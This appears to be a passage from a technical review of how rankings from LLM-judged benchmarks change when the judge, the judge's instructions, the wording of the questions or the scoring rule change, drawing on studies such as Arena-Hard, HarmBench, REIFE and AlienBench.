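### Rerunning a judge and replacing it

Replacing the judge changed the Arena-Hard ranking much more than rerunning the same judge did. Gemini's rankings had an average tau of 0.96 with each other, but only 0.64 with Sonnet 4.5's and 0.42 with Sonnet 4.6's. About one of the 45 pairs of models switched order when Gemini was rerun, compared with about 8 when Sonnet 4.5 replaced it and 13 when Sonnet 4.6 did. With only ten models, the tau of 0.42 is too uncertain to rule out that Gemini's and Sonnet 4.6's rankings are unrelated.

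Claude Haiku's ranking was closer to Gemini's (0.87) than to either Sonnet model's (0.78 and 0.56), so which company made each judge does not alone explain this pattern. On AlpacaEval, the three judges with complete results agreed well, with taus from 0.87 to 0.96.

The Arena-Hard figures come with a serious caveat, because Ayyagari limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. Some judges may penalise incomplete answers more than others do, and this could account for part of the disagreement. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval, where agreement was higher. Every comparison also showed the baseline's answer first, so position bias could have shifted the win rates.

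Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every judge. By a looser test, which requires only a majority of each judge's runs, 10 held.

The seven failures have different causes:

- **Two orderings were unstable under one judge.** The Llama pair is one of them. The other is Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude Haiku 4.5, which Sonnet 4.5 reversed in one run of ten.
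- **Three depended on the judge.** Gemini put Claude Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1 in every run, but Haiku did so in five runs and each Sonnet model in four, which is close to a coin toss. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Self-preference could explain that result, and so could the unfinished answers.
- **Every judge contradicted two.** Both were Ayyagari's own guesses. One was that Qwen3-235B would beat the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B, and the judges preferred the smaller model even after a correction for length. The other was that Claude Opus 4.5 would beat Qwen3-235B. Opus wrote answers 43% shorter, and with a correction for length some judges preferred it.

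Ayyagari chose the 15 orderings by hand, so 8 out of 15 is not an estimate of how many published comparisons would hold up.

### A stricter test, and why the judge failed it

Zhu and Zhang report much worse results. They wanted to know whether a judge could predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. Before collecting data, they set a minimum repeatability for the judge. The judge fell short twice, and they never tested their original question.

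In the first test, a Qwen judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these estimates, repeated the procedure in the same session, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, runs from −1 to 1. The median correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they required.

The estimates had typically moved by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two closest solutions to a problem typically differed by less than a billionth, so a tiny change could reverse their order. In 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was no real difference to rank. The threshold was also strict for such short lists, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four without ties lowers the correlation to 0.80.

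In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions. Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 identical requests a day later and required at least 99 of the rankings to match exactly. Only 78 did. This 0.78 is the share of exact matches, not a correlation. Half of the 22 mismatched rankings differed only by one swap of neighbouring solutions. The same solution came first in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order.

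By that last measure, 1.4% of pairs changed, compared with roughly 5% of verdicts with Gemini in Ayyagari's study. These figures don't show which judge is steadier, because ordering ten solutions in a single reply is a different task from making separate comparisons. But the scoring rule alone can account for the gap between "78% reproducible" and "95% reproducible".

Rankings repeated on different days matched about as often as those repeated on the same day. When Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, a median of 80.5% of rankings matched within a day and 80.0% matched across days. Over five further days, the medians were 81.5% within a day and 81.0% across days. With judges from four providers, the medians within a day ranged from 74% to 88%.

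More repetition could not have made the first test succeed. Zhu and Zhang simulated replacing each probability estimate with the average of up to 500 yes-or-no judgments, a total of 748,000 requests. None of 500 simulated attempts at that size reached the required correlation, because about a third of the groups contained exact ties, and averaging cannot reliably order tied solutions.

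## How the wording of the judge's instructions changes the result

Two people writing a judge's instructions for the same benchmark would word them differently. One might write "Which response is better?" and the other "Choose the better response", and a consistent judge would give the same verdict for both. They might also ask opposite questions, such as "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" The judge's yes-or-no answer should then reverse, but its verdict on the text should stay the same.

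Some differences in wording change the judge's task. If one version tells the judge to put accuracy first and the other lists accuracy among several qualities, a friendly but wrong answer could rightly lose under the first and win under the second. The output format can also change the task, because a judge that must name a winner cannot declare a tie. A changed verdict is therefore a fault only when both versions set the same task, and even then some verdicts would have changed if the judge had been rerun with the same instructions.

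### Rewording a safety test

Few researchers who reword a judge's instructions also rank the models again. Zhang (2026) did so for six models in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, using HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful help in areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright. Each model answered each request once, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each answer harmful or not harmful. Models with a lower share of harmful answers ranked higher.

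Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all defining harm as specific, actionable information that makes the harmful behaviour possible. Half the versions told the judge to split an answer into claims and check each one, and half told it to assess the answer as a whole. Half gave the judge the role of a safety expert, and half gave it no role. These two choices make four types of instructions, and Zhang worded each in three ways.

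The table shows the harmful rates for one type, in which the judge plays an expert and checks separate claims. The last column gives the range over all 12 versions.

| Ranked model | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | All 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0.0–4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 12.1% | 3.9–17.7% |
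| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 18.7% | 4.8–21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 8.3% | 21.1% | 7.9–26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 13.3–37.5% |

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 13.3% under the second wording and 33.3% under the third, for the same answers. But the models ranked in the same order under all three wordings, except that GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 tied under the first.

Across all 12 versions of the instructions, Kendall's tau between two rankings averaged 0.89, so two versions disagreed on average about the order of less than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest harmful rate and MiniMax M2 the lowest, though GPT-4.1 tied with MiniMax M2 under one version. The order in the middle changed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranking third, fourth or fifth depending on the version.

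The ranking mostly held because a stricter wording raised most models' rates together, though by very different amounts. GPT-4.1's rate never changed by more than 2.1 points, probably because few of its answers were borderline.

Most of the variation between versions of the judge's instructions came from copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 400 requests. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. The definition of harm fits instructions for making a weapon better than it fits a paraphrase of a protected book, so it gave the judge less guidance on copyright requests.

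It is unclear why the third wording was stricter. It described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first used "senior AI safety evaluator". The job title cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang's third wordings also raised most models' rates in the versions that gave the judge no role.

Zhang ran each version once, so there is no rerun to compare with, but chance cannot explain the large swings. Even if 10% of verdicts changed in a rerun, a rate calculated from 400 answers would typically move by only √(0.10 / 2 / 400), or about 1.1 points. Chance could explain some of the swaps in the middle of the ranking, where rates were close. Under one version, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 12.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 13.1%. The study has no human labels, so it doesn't show which version best matches what people would call harmful.

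### Asking the opposite question

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested reversed questions on 14 judges. Every judge answered two opposite questions about each item, in four tasks:

- **Truthfulness (1,000 items):** is this answer truthful, or is it not truthful?
- **Jailbreaks (300 items):** did the response provide concrete guidance towards a forbidden goal, or did it avoid doing so?
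- **Toxicity (1,000 items):** is this text toxic, or is it non-toxic?
- **Grammar (1,000 items):** is this sentence grammatically correct, or is it incorrect?

A consistent judge answers yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time by giving the same answer to both.

The table gives the share of contradictions for eight of the judges. Its last column shows how far each judge's overall share of yeses was above or below 50%. A consistent judge would score 0 there whatever the texts, because it would answer yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

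| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
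| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

All four OpenAI judges in the study leaned towards no, and all four Llama judges leaned towards yes. The six Qwen judges were evenly split. Most judges leaned only slightly. GPT-5's −1.4 means it answered no to both questions for roughly 3.7% of items and yes to both for 1.0%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are about 1.8% and 6.6%. The exception is Qwen 2.5 3B, which answered no to both questions for nearly half of all items.

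A judge can have a lean close to zero and still be unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B gave contradictory answers on about two thirds of items, but its lean was only 0.2 points because it answered yes both times about as often as it answered no both times.

Hwang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 judged a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 agreed that the response gave concrete guidance, because it listed specific design elements. When asked instead whether the response avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 also agreed, because the description was only high-level.

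Random variation explains little of the disagreement between answers to opposite questions, at least for GPT-5 mini. When Hwang and colleagues asked it the same questions three times, its answers disagreed for 0.8% of items, compared with 5.7% for opposite questions. They did not repeat this check with the other judges.

The test cannot distinguish a judge that changes its assessment from one that misreads the question. A small model, for example, may have missed the word "not". The scorer also has to convert both answers to a common meaning before comparing them, as Hwang and colleagues did. A judge that answers yes to "Is this correct?" and no to "Does this contain errors?" has given the same verdict twice, but a program that compares only the two words will record a disagreement, making the most consistent judges look the least consistent.

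The study compared verdicts and did not rank any models. Its results apply most directly to benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, such as HarmBench. A judge that tends to answer no would find fewer harmful answers when asked "Is this harmful?" than when asked "Is this safe?", and models with many borderline answers would be affected most. Pairwise benchmarks usually ask which answer is better, and the study did not include the opposite question of which answer is worse.

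### Eight sets of instructions for Arena-Hard

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the judge more than once with each version of the instructions, to separate the effect of the wording from chance. The 500 prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, came from the second version of Arena-Hard, a pairwise benchmark. Each prompt had one fixed answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from the baseline model, o3-mini. Yorke chose these two models because their published results were nearly equal.

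The judge, GPT-4.1, ran at temperature 0 and compared each pair of answers in both orders. Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini on each prompt. The aggregate score runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are level.

The eight setups combine three choices:

- **Criteria:** the judge follows either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or an alternative that puts correctness first and drops the step in which the judge writes its own answer.
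- **Output:** the judge either explains its reasoning before the verdict or gives only the verdict's label.
- **Task description:** the judge either gets no description or reads that the prompt comes from a coding-assistance task.

Yorke ran the standard setup three times and the other seven setups twice each, all on one day. The three standard runs gave scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. The scores were close, but the outcome differed between two runs for 21.2% of prompts on average. This is about four times the rate Ayyagari found with Gemini on Arena-Hard, probably partly because the two models are so evenly matched.

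To find the effect of new instructions, Yorke took the share of outcomes that differed between two setups and subtracted the average test-retest disagreement of those setups. For the accuracy-first criteria, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the standard setup. Rerunning the standard setup changed 21.2%, and rerunning the accuracy-first setup changed 19.3%. The excess is therefore

26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 ≈ 6.7 percentage points.

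| Setup | Outcomes that differ from the standard setup | Outcomes that change in its own rerun | Excess | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |
| Accuracy first and label only | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points | −3.96 |

The coding description was true for only half the prompts. On the coding prompts, the excess was 2.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 5.0), so the description may have had no effect there. On the mathematics prompts, where the description was false, the excess was 5.5 points.

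The accuracy-first criteria changed more outcomes, but the score hardly moved. Some of these changes may be improvements, since the judge was applying different criteria. Yorke had no human labels to check this, but could test a few answers directly. In an earlier run, the standard setup gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win over o3-mini, even though GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the question and o3-mini's passed them all. The accuracy-first setup chose the working program, but so did the standard setup when Yorke repeated it three months later. This case alone therefore cannot show that the new criteria helped.

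### How opposite changes cancel

When Yorke reran the standard setup, most of the changes cancelled out, as they had in Ayyagari's study. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, a difference of 7 prompts out of about 500. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, those 7 prompts could move the score by at most 1.4 points, even if all of them went from a loss to a win. Yorke's score, which also counts how strong each preference was, rose by 1.2.

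Most of the label-only changes were from a named winner to a tie, so they did not cancel out in this way. Compared with the standard setup, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties, and 4.0% switched from one winner to the other. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

Ties pull a score towards 50, and GPT-4.1 mini's small lead disappeared when the judge was asked for only a label. It scored about 53 or 54 in all four setups that asked for reasoning, but between 49 and 50 in all four label-only setups.

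The missing explanation may not be the only cause, because with Arena-Hard's criteria the label-only version also left out the judge's own answer and the step of correcting mistakes. The label-only setups were the most repeatable of the eight, but a judge that often declares a tie can easily repeat itself.

Only 131 of 496 prompts (26%) kept the same outcome in all 17 runs. The unstable ones were mostly close calls. Yorke used one standard run to measure how strongly the judge preferred either answer, then compared the other two standard runs with each other. Outcomes changed for 43% of the prompts that the judge had tied, but for only about 5% of those with a clear winner. These changes don't cancel out for anyone who uses single verdicts, for instance to train a model on the preferred answers.

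A model's rank among many models can change even when its score against one opponent is steady. Yorke added each of the three standard runs to the published judgments of 27 other models and ranked them using Arena-Hard's own formula. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, then 7th, then 11th. Several of its neighbours were within about two points of one another, so a rise of about a point moved it past four of them.

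Those places all come from reruns with unchanged instructions. Yorke tested the new instructions on only one pair of models, so the experiment shows how the instructions affect verdicts and one score, but not whether they would reorder all 28 models.

### When the judge has the right answer

Instructions matter less when the judge can check an answer against a correct one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, mark 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult exam questions. The judges also saw the correct answers. Their instructions were either a bare request, a fuller version with four examples, or a long version with detailed rules and more examples.

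Longer instructions hardly changed the judges' average accuracy of 96.5%, but they did change the kind of mistakes the judges made. With detailed instructions, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. The effect on scores is small, because an accuracy of 96.5% leaves about 21 errors in 600 answers, and 28.9% of those is about six answers, or one point on a model's score.

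The 96.5% accuracy figure is probably too high, because it partly measures how often the judges agreed with one another. For 553 of the 600 answers, the reference verdict was the one that at least 90% of the judge setups had given. The researchers decided only the other 47 by hand.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested ratings of toxicity, which have no single right answer. Longer instructions reduced the judges' average deviation from human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. When told to use a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" but on this scale means halfway between least and most toxic.

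Reducing the judges' reasoning effort affected neither their accuracy nor the kind of mistakes they made on the exam answers. Two differences may explain why Yorke's label-only format had a large effect. Checking an answer against a correct one takes less reasoning than comparing two open-ended answers, and the ten judges, unlike GPT-4.1, can reason privately before they reply. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured only verdicts and ratings, so their results do not show what would happen to a ranking of models.

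### No instructions were best throughout

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for a clearly best set of instructions that every benchmark could adopt. It combined 15 judging procedures with 25 open-weight judges and measured how often each of the 375 combinations chose the answer that people had already marked as better, across four collections of paired answers. This ranks judges and procedures, not the models that wrote the answers.

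In the simplest procedure, the judge picks the better of two answers, following a few rules about format and bias. Averaged over all 25 judges, this procedure agreed with people 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PrePair, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them, had the highest average agreement, at 67.9%. The lowest was 60.8%, for a procedure in which the judge compares several aspects of the answers in a single reply. Most of the elaborate procedures, including debates between several roles played by the same model, did worse than the simplest one.

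The choice of judge mattered much more. Averaged over the 15 procedures, accuracy ranged from 50.3% with Gemma 2B as the judge to 84.2% with Llama 3.1 405B.

PrePair's lead also depended on the judges. It helped weak judges most, and it fell to seventh when Liu and colleagues ranked the procedures by their best result with any judge. The two best procedures by that measure had the judge write its own answer first, as Arena-Hard does. The best combination of judge and procedure used a different procedure in each of the four collections.

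A procedure's accuracy can depend heavily on the questions. One procedure had the judge assess several aspects, such as accuracy and fluency, in separate steps before making a decision. On average it was the most accurate of the 15 on MT-Bench answers, at 72.5%. But on a collection designed to mislead judges, where the worse answer often looks more polished, it was right only 42.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Marking qualities like fluency separately may have given the polished answers too much credit.

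The instructions of well-known benchmarks did not do better overall than the plain procedure. With GPT-4o as the judge, the plain procedure reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for Arena-Hard's instructions and 81.1% for AlpacaEval's. Both sets of instructions beat the plain procedure by more than three percentage points on MT-Bench answers, but they did worse on the misleading pairs and on summaries written to detailed requirements. These figures measure accuracy on single pairs, and a benchmark whose judge makes more errors could still rank models equally well if the errors cancel.

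An earlier study, *PrExMe!* (Leiter and Eger, 2024), tried more than 720 prompt templates on seven open-weight judges that graded translations and summaries, and found that the best output format depended on the judge. OpenOrca-Platypus2 did best with numbers from −100 to 100, while Tower often did best with verbal labels such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous".

Changing the scale could also change the judges' accuracy ranking. The ranking stayed much the same when the scale changed from "0 to 100" to "−100 to 100", but a change to "−1 to +1" could affect it strongly. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that their judges ranked nearly the same under the plain procedure as they did on average across all 15 procedures. Their judges ranged from almost random to very good, which makes the ranking harder to change. In the first phase of Leiter and Eger's study, 12.7% of replies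 to prompts without an example contained no readable score, and the researchers filled these gaps with averages. Some of the changes in ranking may therefore come from judges failing to follow a format rather than assessing the texts differently.

A benchmark that replaces its judge but keeps the old instructions may make the new judge look worse than it is, because instructions that suit one judge may not suit another.

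## How the wording of the questions put to the ranked models changes the result

In this test, the judge and its instructions stay fixed while the ranked models write a new answer to each rewording of the same request. If their order changes, the models may have answered some versions better than others, or they may have answered equally well but in a form that the judge scores differently.

### The early findings

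Most benchmarks insert each question into a template, a fixed frame of instructions, labels and punctuation. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of templates, such as the spacing, capitalization and punctuation after a label like "Passage". In an extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst format reached 56 points on one task, but the median gap across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

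In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. On a task about words that sound alike, GPT-3.5 was the best of several OpenAI models under one wording and the worst under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. They concluded that results from a single prompt give very little information about how good a model is or how it compares with others.

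Neither study used a model judge. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer a model gave the highest probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required the output to match the expected text exactly on most tasks.

### Whether the answers changed or only the scores

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring rules like these caused much of the variation. One of their benchmarks, NarrativeQA, asks questions about stories and scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", one of the model's two words appears in the reference, and one of the reference's two words appears in the answer. Precision and recall are both ½, so the score is

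2 × (½ × ½) / (½ + ½) = 0.5.

If one prompt template leads a model to write "Fifty" and another leads it to write "50", an exact-match rule gives 0 to the answer that is spelled differently from the reference, even though both mean the same thing. A judge that compares meanings can give both answers full credit.

The experiment covered four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered every question under 12 templates. Some templates asked for a set phrase such as "The answer is [choice]", while others ended with just "Response:". Some labeled the answer options with letters and others with numbers. For NarrativeQA, the templates imitated styles such as a quiz show and a court record.

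Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues compared the two rankings of the models using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order. The table gives the average correlations.

| Benchmark | Scored by rules | Scored by the judge, same models | Scored by the judge, all seven models |
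|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | no rule available | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The middle column is the fair comparison because, for the three science benchmarks, the rules ranked only the four open-weight models. Adding the commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are easy to tell apart from the others. On ARC-Challenge, all three score above 93%, while the four open-weight models score about 90% or less. On GPQA, the judge's average of 0.50 for the four open-weight models still leaves their order quite uncertain.

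The largest improvement was on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's accuracy under the rules ranged from 25% (chance level) to 90% across templates. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On MATH, where the rules recognise equivalent formulas, rule-based scores were already as stable as the judge's, so poor scoring rules can be fixed by improving them as well as by using a model judge.

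The judge was also one of the ranked models, but this probably made little difference, because GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same scores when it judged the ARC-Challenge answers.

Hua and colleagues also had three students check 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. Cohen's kappa between the students' majority verdict and the judge's was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. According to the students, 73% of questions were answered correctly under every template or wrongly under every template. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the template. Rigid matching cannot explain this variation, because the students compared answers by meaning. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence that templates matter little, but the result also shows that individual answers change and that the changes largely cancel in the total.

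### How far that conclusion reaches

On the three science benchmarks, the rule compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options, while the judge read the model's written answer. The improvement may therefore come from scoring the written answer, whether or not a judge does the scoring.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) separated the effects of option order, prompt format and scoring method by testing 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, without a judge. The scoring method affected the most answers, which supports Hua and colleagues. Mixtral 8x7B ranked 11th when a program read the models' written answers, but first in one of the setups that compared probabilities.

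But the format also mattered when the scoring method stayed the same. In two formats that differed only in how they labelled the options, Gemma 4 31B came first with letters and Qwen3 14B with digits, whatever the order of the options. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers the program could not parse, so a judge might have removed this difference too.

Rewording the questions changed the ranking much less than rewording the template around them. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Most models became less accurate, but Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. In Parupudi's study, tau between the standard setup and the others averaged only 0.42.

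Two differences between the studies probably account for much of this gap. The 34 models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so their scores were further apart. Lunardi and colleagues also drew a wording at random for each question, so a phrase that confused a model on one question was absent from the next. A template changes every question in the same way, so its effects are less likely to cancel out.

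Some changes make a question harder to read, and we shouldn't expect better scoring to remove their effect. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray quotation marks and similar noise to standard benchmarks. A single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which would leave Spearman's correlation between the two rankings at 0.94. Word-level noise such as typos lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points in the worst case. Paraphrases lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by at most 1.2 points, but they lowered the score of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. Losses can reorder a ranking only when they differ between models, as they do here.

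### When there is no correct answer to check against

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge only checked whether an answer matched the reference, so it could ignore style. A judge on Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval picks the answer it prefers, which may depend partly on style. If rewording a question leads one model to write a list and another to write an essay, both answers may still be correct, but the judge's preference could change. Stable verdicts on correctness therefore do not show that preferences would be stable.

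Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) come closer to this situation in *AlienBench*. They asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet. Three judges then checked ten features, such as movement, and gave a point for each that differs in kind from those of Earth's animals. A creature with six legs gets no point for movement, but one that rolls does. The request is open-ended and has no correct answer, although the judges score by a rule rather than by which description they like.

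The original wording was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five alternatives, and every model answered each one ten times. The table shows where six of the models would rank by average score under each wording.

| Model | Original | A: "Picture an organism…" | B: "Describe, in detail…" | C: "…a living being that evolved…" | D: "…what it looks like and how it lives" | E: "Envision a creature…" |
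|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 7 | 5 (tied) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 (tied) | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed the same when the wording changed, but the middle changed a lot. The Spearman correlation between the rankings from two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Only one of the 15 pairs of wordings reached 0.9, which Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen set as their standard for a stable ranking.

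Chance explains part of this, because ten answers are few. Under the original wording, the variance between the models' true averages is about 1.65, and the average of ten answers has a noise variance of about 0.31. Two runs with the same wording should therefore correlate at roughly

1.65 / (1.65 + 0.31) ≈ 0.84.

The median between two of the new wordings was 0.73, so rewording probably did change the order, but a standard of 0.9 would have been hard to meet even without rewording. Some individual changes are too large to be explained by chance. For example, Qwen3.8 27B averaged 7.03 points under wording C and 3.47 under wording E, a difference about 3.5 times its standard error.

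The wordings may also differ slightly in meaning. Wording A raised every model's score, by 2.4 points on average, perhaps because "organism" suggests plants and microbes as well as animals. Longer descriptions also tend to score higher, because a feature missing from the description gets no point.

Another version of the request explicitly changed the task by asking for a creature "as different from any Earth creature as possible". GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 3.07 to 9.61, and Ministral 3 14B fell from first place to ninth. The original ranking therefore reflects how far models depart from Earth's animals without being asked to, and is only weak evidence of how far they are able to depart from them.

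Tests of misaligned behaviour have a similar problem, because their judges often assess conduct without a reference answer. In a 2026 experiment, 14 models answered reworded versions of seven prompts that test honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Rewording the sycophancy prompts changed nearly every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion. The effects of particular wordings varied across models and tests, except that presenting a situation as hypothetical consistently made answers more sycophantic. With only two or three prompts per test, the experiment is too small to show which wordings matter in general, and it did not compare rankings.

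### Averaging over several wordings

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed multi-prompt evaluation, which tests each model on many wordings of the same task and then summarises its results. The right summary depends on how the model will be used. A company that will tune its own prompt may care about a model's best result, while a public chatbot has to work well however people phrase their questions. The choice of summary can change the ranking. On one set of language tasks, models built on LLaMA matched those built on Google's T5 when each was scored on its best wording, but did worse on average across wordings.

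When the *AlienBench* scores are averaged equally over all six wordings, the ten models rank in the same order as under the original wording, except that Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 5.5 swap fifth and sixth place. Wording E alone orders 10 of the 45 pairs of models differently from that average. The original wording was a good choice in this case, but nobody could have known that without trying the others.

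Testing more wordings requires more answers and more judging. The five extra wordings raised the number of answers per model from 30 to 80, and three judges evaluated each one. Ten wordings of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would require 5,000 answers and 10,000 verdicts for each ranked model. At the 2024 price of about $20 per 1,000 verdicts, judging one model would cost about $200 instead of $20. The baseline model would also need to answer the new wordings.

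A cheaper method is to test only some combinations of wording and question and estimate the rest. Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, do this with a formula of the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a is how easy the template makes the questions for the model, and b is how hard the question is. The method fits these values to the available answers and uses them to predict the missing ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions, it estimates the range of a model's scores over 100 templates with the computation needed for two to four ordinary evaluations. The simplest version assumes that a template helps or hurts equally on every question, so it can miss a template that hurts only on certain questions.

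Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open-weight models. Llama 3 70B had the highest average score across MMLU's 57 subjects under every template. Within a single subject, most models scored around 10 points higher with their best template than with their worst. A user who cares about one subject therefore has more reason to test several wordings than someone who reads only the overall ranking.

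## How verdicts are turned into a score

Someone has to decide how to count a judge's verdicts, and reasonable rules can put the same models in different orders. Suppose a judge compares models P and Q with the same baseline on 100 questions each, with these invented results:

| Verdict | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Much better than the baseline | 30 | 5 |
| Slightly better | 15 | 33 |
| Tie | 10 | 30 |
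| Slightly worse | 35 | 17 |
| Much worse | 10 | 15 |

If only wins count, P leads by 45% to 38%. If a tie counts as half a win, Q leads by 53% to 50%. If a strong preference also counts as three ordinary ones, P leads again, by 61% to 45%. The best rule depends on the purpose. A company that wants to replace the baseline model without annoying its users might prefer Q, because it does worse than the baseline on 32 questions, compared with 45 for P.

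### Ties and strong preferences

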